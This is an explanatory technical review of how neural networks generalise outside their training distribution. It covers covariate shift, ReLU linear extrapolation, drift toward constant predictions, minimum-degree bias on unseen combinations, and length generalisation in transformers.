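# How neural networks generalise outside their training distribution: extrapolating at once versus learning step by step at the edge

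## What it means to be outside the training distribution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Networks usually do well on new cases that resemble those examples, but their performance can fall a long way on cases that don't. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise tumours in lymph-node slides from three hospitals. On slides from those hospitals, it scored 0.998 at separating tumour from normal tissue, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On slides from another hospital, which used a different staining procedure, it scored 0.754. Research on such cases is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation.

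### Training a network, then using it

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives the example of a network that labels pictures as cat or not cat. The network receives a picture of 28 by 28 pixels as a list of 784 numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, often max(0, z). The last layer gives a probability for each label. During training, a loss function measures how wrong each output is, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss across the whole set of examples.

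Once training stops, the network is a fixed function, so its mistakes no longer change its weights. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that this is also true of language models, which learn by predicting the next word or word fragment of a text. Their weights stay frozen while they generate text.

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. Its support is the set of inputs that it can produce, however rarely. A distribution shift occurs when the inputs that a network meets in use come from a different distribution. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, write the probability of an input x together with its correct output y as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), and either factor can change. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while the right answer to each input stays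 the same, as with the differently stained slides. The other factor, p(y|x), changes when the right answer to an input changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something positive.

The support of the training distribution matters because low average loss on that distribution guarantees nothing about inputs outside it. Suppose that no input is more than κ times as probable in use as it was in training, and that the right answers have not changed. Then the average loss in use is at most κ times the average loss on the training distribution, since no input's contribution can grow by more than that factor. If some inputs that occur in use had probability zero in training, no finite κ exists and this bound does not apply. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "extrapolation" for prediction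 outside the support, and observes that a network's performance there can be arbitrarily poor unless someone builds in further knowledge of the problem.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove a bound that has the same limitation. The expected loss in use is at most the training loss, plus 2BΔ, plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. B is the largest possible loss. Δ is the total variation distance between the training distribution and the distribution in use, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one event. When the supports do not overlap, Δ equals 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so it does not rule out any loss.

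### Four ways of being outside

The description "out of distribution" is incomplete unless it specifies how the test data differ from the training data. Four kinds of difference recur in the experimental literature, and a network that handles one may fail at another.

The new inputs may differ from the training data only in size or length. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on puzzles about strings of letters, such as moving every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Models trained only on four-letter strings could not handle strings of three or five letters. They tended to add or drop letters until their working was the same length as in training.

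An input can also fall outside the training distribution by combining familiar parts in a new way. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, introduced a set of commands called SCAN, in which "jump thrice" should produce the output JUMP JUMP JUMP. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) describes a version of the test in which the training data contain "jump" only on its own, but other verbs with all their modifiers. The model is then tested on every combined use of "jump". Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test with two letter operations, which make four ordered pairs. After training on three of the pairs, their models gave a fully correct response on the fourth in 0.01% of cases, against 100% on familiar pairs. Oddly, the intermediate steps were always right, and the errors were in the final answers. These models were trained only on letter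 puzzles, so the figures illustrate this kind of novelty but don't measure how current commercial systems perform.

A broken correlation is harder to notice, because nothing in the input need look strange. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in red or green ink. In training, the colour goes closely with the label; in the test, the relation flips. A network that has learned to go by colour will then be wrong most of the time, although it has met both colours and all the digit shapes before. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate this formally from the appearance of new features. Let z stand for a feature that does not cause the label, with probability p(z) in training and q(z) in the test. Over the set S of features that occur in only one of the two, they define

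D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

and over the set T of features that occur in both,

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

D_div measures how much is new, and D_cor measures how much the relation between familiar features and the labels has changed. Most of the standard datasets measured had a lot of one and little of the other. Most of the special training methods tested beat ordinary training on at most one of these two groups of datasets, which is a good reason not to treat "robust to distribution shift" as a single property.

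Finally, the content may be wholly new. *OODBench* (2026) defines this strictly for image labels, as a label with probability zero under the training distribution. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tests a simple case by training language models on data without the number zero. The models struggled with problems that involved it.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and Netanyahu and colleagues use this to turn a larger input into a new combination of familiar parts. Suppose a network has seen inputs from 0 to 10 and must now predict at 12. One can rewrite 12 as 9 + 3, a known starting point plus a known difference. They prove that prediction can then succeed if the training data cover enough of the other combinations and the true function is simple enough to be written as an inner product of one set of features of the starting point and another of the difference.

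Outsiders seldom know what a large language model's training data contained. Hupkes and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to tell whether a reported success was generalisation at all. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes. Typos are therefore reliably new to the model, and the experimenters can add as many as they like. Much of the clean evidence on generalisation outside the training distribution comes from small, artificial set-ups like this one.

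### Why the convex hull is a poor test of novelty

An older, geometric definition of novelty treats each input as a point with one coordinate per number, so a 28-by-28 greyscale picture is a point in 784 dimensions. The convex hull of the training points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Prediction is called interpolation for inputs inside the hull and extrapolation for inputs outside it.

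Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that by this definition almost everything is extrapolation. They start from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, which is about eleven trillion for d = 100. They found much the same with real images when they passed CIFAR, a standard set of small colour photographs, through a trained network that turns each photograph into 512 numbers. With only 10 of those numbers, 92% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. This fell to 21% with 20 numbers and to zero with 30.

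A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction, and a space with many dimensions has many directions in which this can happen. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that the effect occurs even without a distribution shift. The hull is therefore not a valid test of novelty, and being outside it doesn't indicate that a network will fail. Ordinary test photographs can fall outside the hull even though they come from the same source as the training photographs and networks label them accurately.

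Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that Balestriero and colleagues had measured in the wrong space. He trained an autoencoder, a second network, to compress the activity of the 128 neurons just before a classifier's output into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. Balestriero and colleagues had considered data of low intrinsic dimension and found that it did not help, because a curve winding through many dimensions still has a high-dimensional hull. The autoencoder in effect straightens the curve before the hull is measured. Whether an image counts as interpolation therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot agreed with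 Balestriero and colleagues that being inside the hull predicts accuracy poorly, and found that closeness to the training examples predicts it better.

### Many functions fit the same data

Closeness to the training data is a rough guide to the risk of error, but it does not determine the right answer further out. Infinitely many functions can agree to within any given tolerance on the training window, the limited range of inputs that the data cover, and still differ beyond it. Aguilar and colleagues call this a problem of identifiability, because the data do not identify which function produced them.

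Their example is sin(x) on the window from −π to π. Its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, which matches the sine's value and first nine derivatives at zero, is

T₉(x) = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!.

| x | sin(x) | T₉(x) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 1.0000035 | 0.0000035 |
| π (edge of the window) | 0 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |
| 4 | −0.757 | −0.662 | 0.095 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.90 | 11.90 |
| 3π | 0 | 796 | 796 |

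The two curves look identical on a graph of the window. Half the window's width past its edge, they differ by nearly 12, even though the sine never exceeds 1.

Aguilar and colleagues note that perfect measurements could still distinguish the two inside the window, since 0.0069 is not zero, but they prove that noise limits how reliably any test can do so. Let n be the number of measurements, σ the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in each, and ε the root-mean-square gap between the two candidates on the window. No test using only data from the window can guarantee a probability of being right above Φ(√n ε / 2σ) whichever candidate is true, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and its polynomial, with measurements spread evenly over the window, ε is about 0.0015. A thousand measurements with σ = 0.1 therefore allow at most 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. With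 the same noise, twenty measurements at x = 4, less than one unit past the edge, allow 98%.

A little data from just outside the training range is therefore far more useful than a lot from inside it. Aguilar and colleagues also tested this as a practical method in 300 trials, in which a program chose among four ways of representing the input to a model of the sine. When it scored the candidates on a strip just past the edge of the training data, it chose the periodic representation every time. With cross-validation, which scores candidates on held-back pieces of the training data, it chose the periodic one in 81% of trials and a polynomial in the rest.

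Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Without data from outside the training distribution, this bias determines how the learner extrapolates. In a network, it comes from the architecture, the training procedure and the form of the inputs, and it is not guaranteed to favour the true function. An ordinary network that Aguilar and colleagues trained on the sine followed neither curve beyond the window.

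### Answering at once, or extending the range

Zero-shot extrapolation means answering OOD inputs with the weights fixed and no examples of the new kind. Its success depends on whether the inductive bias suits the problem. One-shot learning supplies one such example, which for language models usually goes into the prompt, the text the model receives. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, distinguishes zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot use by the number of demonstrations in the prompt, with no change to the weights. On the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstration, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The number of shots in this usage does not indicate whether the task itself was new to the model.

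In AI safety debates, "one-shot" instead describes a situation that allows only one attempt, with no way to recover from failure. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses the term this way, and Eliezer Yudkowsky means something similar by the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin*. A system could face such an attempt even after seeing thousands of worked examples.

Edge learning changes the network's weights by training it on cases just beyond its current range, then repeating this as the range grows. For the sine, this would mean fitting the window up to π, adding measurements up to 4, fitting again, and moving on to 5. At each step the network has to extrapolate only a short way, where the rival functions still nearly agree, and the new measurements then rule out some of them before they can cause large errors.

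Models can learn quickly from small amounts of new data. Zhao and colleagues found that their models learned unseen letter operations once about 0.015% of the further training data contained them. In *Nothing from Something*, a few examples containing zero raised accuracy fast, and faster in a model that had already learned from ordinary language. These results fall short of edge learning because the added examples were of the same kind as the test examples, the researchers already knew the right answers, and there was only one step, whereas edge learning needs a long series. At a real frontier, someone or something has to supply correct answers, errors may build up from one step to the next, and new training can overwrite old abilities.

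A network can extrapolate far beyond its training data in one step, relying on its inductive bias, or it can take many small steps and be corrected after each. How far can a network generalise with each approach, and how does each go wrong? These questions apply to a network's behaviour as well as its capabilities.

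## How a trained network continues a function past its data

A network's output on an input unlike its training examples depends on the function it computed before training and on the corrections that training then made elsewhere. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos published a formula for this in 2020, which Guo, He and Morel (2026) extend in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*. Let f(x, Θ) be the output on input x with weights Θ. If training moves the weights continuously downhill on the average loss from time 0 to time T, then

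f(x, Θ_T) = f(x, Θ₀) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, xₙ) eₙ(t) dt.

Here eₙ(t) is the derivative of the loss on the nth of N training examples with respect to the network's output. K_t(x, xₙ) is the inner product of two gradients, which measure how the outputs at x and xₙ respond to small changes in each weight. The formula follows from the chain rule. Changing the weights to reduce the error at xₙ also shifts the output at x, and K_t measures how strongly.

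An input can be far from every training example in ordinary distance and still have a large K_t with some of them. The architecture determines the gradients, and therefore how corrections spread into regions without data. Guo and colleagues derive similar formulas for the common training algorithms when the network's activation functions (the nonlinear functions in each layer) are smooth. The shape of the activation function largely determines how the network continues a function past its data.

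### Straight lines beyond the last bend

The most studied activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). With a single input x, a hidden unit computes max(0, wx + b), which is flat on one side of x = −b/w and a sloping line on the other. A sum of such units bends at each of these points and is straight in between, so it continues as a straight line past the outermost bend. A bend outside the training range has no effect on the training loss, so training does not place bends there to match the true function.

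In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on the function x² for x between −3 and 3. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so a ReLU network that fits well there continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. At x = 10 this line gives 51, but x² is 100. The gap is x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², which grows from 1 at x = 4 to 9,409 at x = 100.

More data from the same range can't correct this. When Rocha and colleagues increased the training points from 5 to 150, a twelve-unit network's error inside the range fell about eightfold. The number of bends in use rose only from ten to twelve, the maximum for twelve units, so most of the gain came from placing the bends better. Beyond 3, a better fit only brings the line's slope closer to 6.

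With many inputs, the same thing happens along every ray leaving the origin. A ReLU network has finitely many straight pieces, so it must become linear along a ray eventually, though this alone doesn't rule out bends far beyond the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the change comes quickly in two-layer networks. Let v be a direction and t the distance travelled along it. The slope

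[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h

comes within ε of a constant β_v once t is of order 1/ε. The constant depends on the direction and the training data. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained on squared error in infinitesimal steps, a case in which K_t stays fixed throughout training.

Xu and colleagues then tested ordinary two- and four-layer networks across more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each combination, they drew 5,000 random directions, followed the network's predictions outwards from the edge of the data, and fitted a straight line to them. In more than 96% of cases, the line explained over 99% of the variation. The predictions therefore usually become linear almost at the edge of the training range.

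Activation functions that level off produce plateaus. When Rocha and colleagues trained a network of sigmoid units, which are S-shaped, on x², its output flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is common in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A single GELU unit is flat on one side, but fitting x² generally requires units facing both ways, and 14 of 15 trained GELU networks grew without limit in both directions. One returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

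*Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves that fully connected networks of any fixed depth cannot continue a periodic function. Far along any ray, a ReLU network approaches a linear function and a network with the S-shaped tanh function approaches a constant, so neither repeats the pattern.

Ziyin and colleagues' remedy is the activation function x + sin²(x), which they call Snake. A plain sine would also repeat, but it makes training difficult, because shifting a unit's input by 2π doesn't change its output and the loss has infinitely many local minima. Snake never decreases, so it trains more easily. A Snake network trained on a stretch of the sine continued it at the right frequency, with a slightly wrong amplitude. They also prove that some set of weights lets a wide enough Snake network approximate any well-behaved periodic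 function along the whole number line, though the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find those weights.

### Building in the non-linear steps

A network that continues in straight lines should continue a linear function correctly, and Xu and colleagues prove that it does, in their idealised setting, if there are enough training inputs and they cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input variable had always been positive in training, or had never varied. Even for a linear function, then, the training data must show how the output responds in each direction.

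Most tasks are not linear, yet some networks extrapolate on them. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the architecture or the form of the input already contains the task's non-linear steps, so the trained parts need to learn only linear steps. They call this linear algorithmic alignment.

Their main example is finding the shortest path between two points in a network of roads. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves it by repeating one update:

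d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [d_{k−1}(v) + w(v, u)].

Here d_k(u) is the shortest distance from the start to point u in at most k steps, and w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. A graph neural network has a similar structure. It keeps a list of numbers for each point, and updates the list by applying a small trained network to each neighbour and combining the results. If it combines them by taking the minimum, the small network only has to learn addition, which is linear. If it adds them up, which is more common, the small network also has to approximate the minimum, and outside the training range its approximation follows straight lines.

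Xu and colleagues trained both versions on graphs of 20 to 40 points with road lengths from 1 to 5, then tested them on graphs of 50 to 70 points, with lengths up to 10 in the harder test. The version with the minimum built in extrapolated well and the summing version did not, although the difference was smaller on graphs like those used in training. The test was limited, however, because the larger graphs did not require more steps of calculation. The networks ran three rounds of updates, and the experimenters chose start and end points that three rounds could connect.

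Changing the input can have the same effect. In another experiment, the network had to predict the velocities of stars pulling on one another by gravity. Given only masses, positions and velocities, it had to learn a non-linear law. Xu and colleagues added a quantity for each pair of stars, the mass of one times the displacement between them, divided by the cube of their distance. The network could in principle have computed this from the raw inputs, but supplying it made the remaining task nearly linear, and predictions improved for stars twice as heavy as in training and for distances shorter than any in training.

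In both examples, the designer already knew the algorithm or the physical law. An approximate match may not be enough. Two-layer networks with a squaring activation function continued a quadratic accurately, but four-layer networks did not, because the extra layers produce higher powers. Xu and colleagues prove their hypothesis only for a simple graph task, which is to find the largest number of neighbours that any point has.

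Rocha and colleagues go further and argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when its computation is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. On this view, more data and larger networks improve the approximation within the training range but do not make it valid elsewhere.

### Falling back on the best constant guess

With images and text, networks often behave quite differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs grow stranger, predictions drift towards a constant. The constant is close to the single answer that would have given the lowest average training loss if the network could not see its input at all:

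f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σₙ ℓ(f, yₙ).

They call this the optimal constant solution. For squared error, it is the average of the training labels. For a classifier trained in the usual way, it is the frequency of each class, so the classifier becomes less confident as its predictions approach those frequencies.

The evidence comes from eight datasets:

| Training data | Stranger test inputs |
|---|---|
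| CIFAR-10, small photographs | Photographs with synthetic corruptions |
| ImageNet, photographs of many kinds of object | Artistic renditions and sketches |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | Photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17 | New subclasses of the same classes |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | New subclasses of the same classes |
| SkinLesionPixels, skin images | Patients from other countries |
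| UTKFace, faces labelled by age | Blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

Kang and colleagues measured how unusual the test inputs were by training a separate, simple classifier to tell them from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the main network's predictions usually were to the constant. This held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others because, to amplify the shift, they kept only test reviews that the model had misclassified. This may also have selected reviews on which the model was already unsure.

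The proposed explanation is that training makes the weights in each layer respond mainly to the few directions in which the internal signals of familiar inputs lie. The signal from an unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so it would shrink from layer to layer, leaving the contribution of the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant solution. They also prove, for a simplified class of deep ReLU networks, that only a very narrow set of directions in each layer can keep the final output large.

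A designer can use this drift to make a system cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each option in a task with ten classes of image, where a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −4 and declining to answer scores 0. The system chose the option with the highest predicted reward. Always guessing the same class is right one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, compared with 0 for declining. As noise made the images stranger, the predictions moved towards these averages and the system declined more often. An ordinary classifier kept guessing because its training labels never included declining. Across four datasets, the reward-predicting system increasingly outperformed the classifier as the inputs grew stranger.

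The drift has known exceptions. Images deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger internal signals and moved its predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise on faces had the same effect on a network that estimated age, which predicted higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They cannot yet predict which kinds of unusual input will produce the drift, so a system that relied on it for safety could fail on inputs that resemble a feature it had learned to use.

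Rocha and colleagues suggest that predictions drift in some networks and follow straight lines in others because the networks differ. A classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1, and many large networks contain normalisation layers that keep internal signals within bounds, whereas a plain network predicting a number has neither limit. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw signals shrink in networks without normalisation and predictions drift in models whose outputs had no upper limit.

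The two results also concern different kinds of unusual input. Xu and colleagues' result covers inputs that move ever further in one direction, so their values grow without limit. Kang and colleagues' theory assumes inputs of bounded size. Blurring a photograph or redrawing it as a sketch, for example, changes its pattern but keeps its pixel values in their usual range. A single network can show both effects. If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling its input exactly doubles its output, but an input in a direction that its weights scale down to almost nothing gives an output near zero.

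### The lowest-degree rule for unseen combinations

When the inputs are yes-or-no values, nothing can lie further out, but some combinations may be missing from the training data. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. They write each input as +1 or −1, which allows any function of the inputs to be written as a sum of products. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. The majority vote of three voters, for example, is

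Maj = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃),

which has degree 3.

Suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero on every training example, and adding any multiple of it to the majority function leaves the fit perfect. Adding ½x₃(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) cancels the term of degree 3 and gives

g = ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃),

which has degree 2. If voters 1 and 2 do both vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, the majority is −1, but g equals +1. The simpler formula gives the election to the wrong side.

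Abbe and colleagues found that, of all the functions that fit the training data, several kinds of network learn the one with the least weight on high-degree products of the inputs, which they call the minimum-degree interpolator. They prove this for random-features models, in which only the last layer is trained, when the target function depends on a few of a very large number of inputs. They also prove it for two kinds of linear network when one input never varies in training. The evidence for transformers is experimental. A transformer trained on the product x₀x₁, without the case in which both inputs are −1, learned something very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1. That formula gives −3 for the missing case, where the true product is 1.

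*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the minimum-degree function does not depend on an input that never varied in training. The function therefore cannot be right if that input matters later.

The bias is weaker in some networks. Ordinary multilayer networks learned a mixture of the minimum-degree function and the true one, and high learning rates can increase the share of the true one. The transformers in the main experiments could attend to all positions, but in models that generate text, each position can usually attend only to earlier ones. When Abbe and colleagues imposed this restriction and also removed the information about position, the bias largely disappeared for two of the eight arrangements tested, where the function learned was about half the true product. When they restored the position information,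 the bias was strong in nearly all eight. The result is good evidence about what simple networks do with missing combinations, but a poor basis for predicting what a particular language model will do.

Abbe and colleagues also used the bias to teach a network parity, the product of all the inputs, by adding the missing cases gradually. They trained first on examples containing at most one −1, then at most two, and so on. At each stage the network can fit the data with a function of slightly higher degree than before, which builds on the products it has already learned. With this curriculum, a network learned the parity of 30 inputs. The same network failed when trained on all the examples together, even with 100,000 of them. This is edge learning in a favourable setting, because the experimenters had correct answers for every stage and knew which cases were the next hardest.

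### Functions with provable extrapolation

So far, successful extrapolation has required either a built-in structure that matches the task or training data from the new region. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves that extrapolation can also succeed when the true function is smooth enough. The theorems apply to holomorphic functions, such as polynomials, the sine and the exponential, which remain differentiable when their inputs are complex numbers.

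Smoothness at each point would not be enough by itself, since the sine and its Taylor polynomial are both smooth but soon separate outside the training window. Adcock and colleagues therefore also assume that the function stays holomorphic, and no larger than 1 in absolute value, well beyond the window. For each input i, take an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1, which extends along the real line from −aᵢ to aᵢ. A number bᵢ ≥ 0 describes how rough the function is in that input, and ε is a fixed budget. The assumption must hold on every set of ellipses for which

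Σᵢ bᵢ(aᵢ − 1) ≤ ε.

The training inputs are independent random draws, uniform between −1 and 1 in every coordinate. The test inputs can have any distribution, provided that coordinate i stays between −ωᵢ and ωᵢ. They may even all lie outside the training range. To say how large ωᵢ can be, choose a number p between 0 and 1 and define

rᵢ = (ωᵢ + √(ωᵢ² − 1))^(2/p − 1).

The theorem requires that Σᵢ bᵢ(rᵢ − 1) < ε and that the products bᵢrᵢ decrease quickly enough from one coordinate to the next. Then, with high probability, a network trained on m examples with exact labels has a maximum error in the test region of at most a constant times (m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p).

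These conditions are demanding even for a modest extension. With one input, ω = 1.25 and p = ½, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m. Then r = 2³ = 8, and the requirement becomes 7b < ε. The guarantee extends to 1.25 only if the function stays holomorphic and bounded on ellipses reaching past 8. As p approaches 1, the ellipses need to reach only a little past 2, but the guaranteed rate of improvement falls towards zero. With many inputs, the test range can be much wider in the later coordinates if the function is very smooth in them.

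The guarantee also depends on nearly exact labels. Label errors add a term proportional to the square root of the sum of their squares, divided by about log² m. If every label has an error of the same size, this term grows with the number of examples.

Within these limits, the theorems count against the rule proposed by Rocha and colleagues. The fitted functions are approximations that need not share the structure of the process behind the data, yet with exact labels their error outside the training range can be made as small as one likes. Adcock and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained an ordinary fully connected network on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. Its error outside the training range kept falling as they added examples from inside the range, though more slowly than its error inside.

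The theorems apply to networks that Adcock and colleagues construct from tanh units to imitate polynomials, not to ordinary networks, and they guarantee no better performance than polynomials would give. They also require the function to be holomorphic, which excludes any function with a jump or a sharp corner. The shortest-path algorithm takes a minimum, which has such corners, so the theorems do not cover that task, although a network with the minimum built in extrapolated well on it.

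## Longer and harder problems with the weights fixed

Length generalisation means solving longer instances of a task than any seen in training. For example, the rule for adding two numbers is the same however long they are, so a network that learned it from short sums could also add long ones. Length generalisation is the cleanest test of zero-shot extrapolation in language models, because the experimenter controls how test inputs differ from the training data and can compute every right answer.

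### What goes wrong at the first unseen length

Transformers trained on ordinary written sums usually fail as soon as the numbers are longer than those in training. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), a small transformer learned to add numbers of up to seven digits but could not add eight-digit numbers. Another model, trained on numbers of up to three digits, answered 8465 + 3541 with 1197. The correct answer is 12,006. The sum of 846 and 351 is 1197, as if the model had dropped a digit from each number.

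Models can fail on shorter numbers too. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) describes a model for which about 90% of the training numbers had 60 digits. It was perfect on a test with the same mix of lengths, but got only 1.4% right when the test spread the lengths evenly. The model failed because it had learned a procedure that depended on the length of the numbers, not because longer sums need more work.

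One reason is that a transformer has to find matching digits by their position. To add 123 + 456, it must pair 1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6, which are each four places apart. In 1234 + 5678, the matching digits are five places apart. A model that had learned to pair digits four places apart would get every three-digit sum right but pair the wrong digits in every four-digit sum. Carrying is also difficult because the first digit of an answer can depend on the last column, as in 381 + 619 = 1000, but a language model normally writes the first digit first.

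Better information about position helps a good deal. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, encoded the distances between symbols instead of their absolute positions, and models trained on five-digit numbers could then add fifteen-digit ones. The method in *Position Coupling* (2024) gives digits of the same place value the same position label. Models trained on sums of up to 10 digits could add 70-digit numbers, and those trained on up to 30 digits could add 200-digit numbers. Here the designer has supplied part of the algorithm, as with the graph network that had the minimum built in. The gains can also be fragile. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports over 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on up to 40 digits, but this generalisation was not robust.

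Encoding distances did not work for multiplication. Models trained on five-digit by three-digit products could multiply 35-digit numbers by three-digit ones only after Jelassi and colleagues added between 10 and 50 long examples to the training set. This is not zero-shot extrapolation, because the models had seen examples of the new length.

### Tasks with a short program

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general rule for which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. It uses RASP-L, a version of the programming language RASP, whose basic operations match what a transformer's layers can do. A program can apply the same function at every position, or let each position collect information from earlier ones. It can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L also forbids most arithmetic on positions,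 such as finding the middle of the input, because a network is unlikely to learn such operations in a form that works at every length.

They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

- **Realisability:** a single setting of the weights can solve the task at every length.
- **Simplicity:** someone can write that solution as a short RASP-L program.
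- **Diversity:** the training data rule out every shorter program that works only on the training distribution.

Counting from one number to another meets these conditions. The program finds the two endpoints, reads the latest number written, and either adds one or stops. Models trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of up to 150. Models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all, because the data did not rule out shortcuts tied to that length.

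A small change to a copying task can affect whether models generalise to longer strings. If every symbol in a string is different, a model can find the symbol it has just copied and write the one that followed it. Models trained on strings of up to 40 different symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. This method fails when the string contains only two symbols, repeated many times, because the model has to track its exact position. Models trained on those strings did not generalise to longer ones.

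For addition, Zhou and colleagues put matching labels before digits of the same place value, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7 and the model could pair digits by label. They also tried writing the answer from the last digit to the first, so that each carry came from the digit just written. With labels, models using either order generalised to longer random sums, which rarely need long carries. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, most runs with reversed answers were perfect once training had gone beyond 40 digits, while runs with answers in the usual order did not generalise at all. Models using the usual order did generalise after training that included carries of every length, as the diversity condition would predict.

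This account does better than the lowest-degree rule on at least one simple task, where Zhou and colleagues show that the rule wrongly predicts a transformer's behaviour. But it is still a conjecture about what is likely, and failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists.

Huang and colleagues later proved a version of the conjecture for C-RASP, a related language based on counting. As *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains, if a C-RASP program exists for a task, a transformer provably generalises to longer inputs under an idealised model of training. The theorem does not give a sufficient length for the training examples.

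### How long the training examples must be

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no general method can compute this length for C-RASP. The result holds even when the learner knows a limit on the size of the true program and receives the right answer for every string up to length N. Only finitely many programs are within the size limit, so the learner will identify the right one if N is large enough to distinguish any two that differ. Such an N always exists, but no general method can calculate it from the size limit.

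The proof uses C-RASP programs that check whether the numbers of different letters in a string satisfy an equation such as x · y = z. Combining such checks turns any polynomial equation into a program that accepts some string only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers. If N were computable, one could find out whether a solution exists by testing every string up to length N. Yuri Matiyasevich, in answering Hilbert's tenth problem, proved that no algorithm can do this for all equations. The necessary length N must therefore grow faster than any computable function, even for programs in which one count is nested inside another only once.

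The result also holds for two-layer transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, the operation that collects information from other positions. If the transformer also rounds inside attention, a computable limit exists. Strings of length exponential in the transformer's size are always enough, and in the worst case necessary. For example, some small transformers with p bits of precision accept only strings with at least 2^p copies of the letter a, so on all shorter strings they behave like a transformer that rejects everything.

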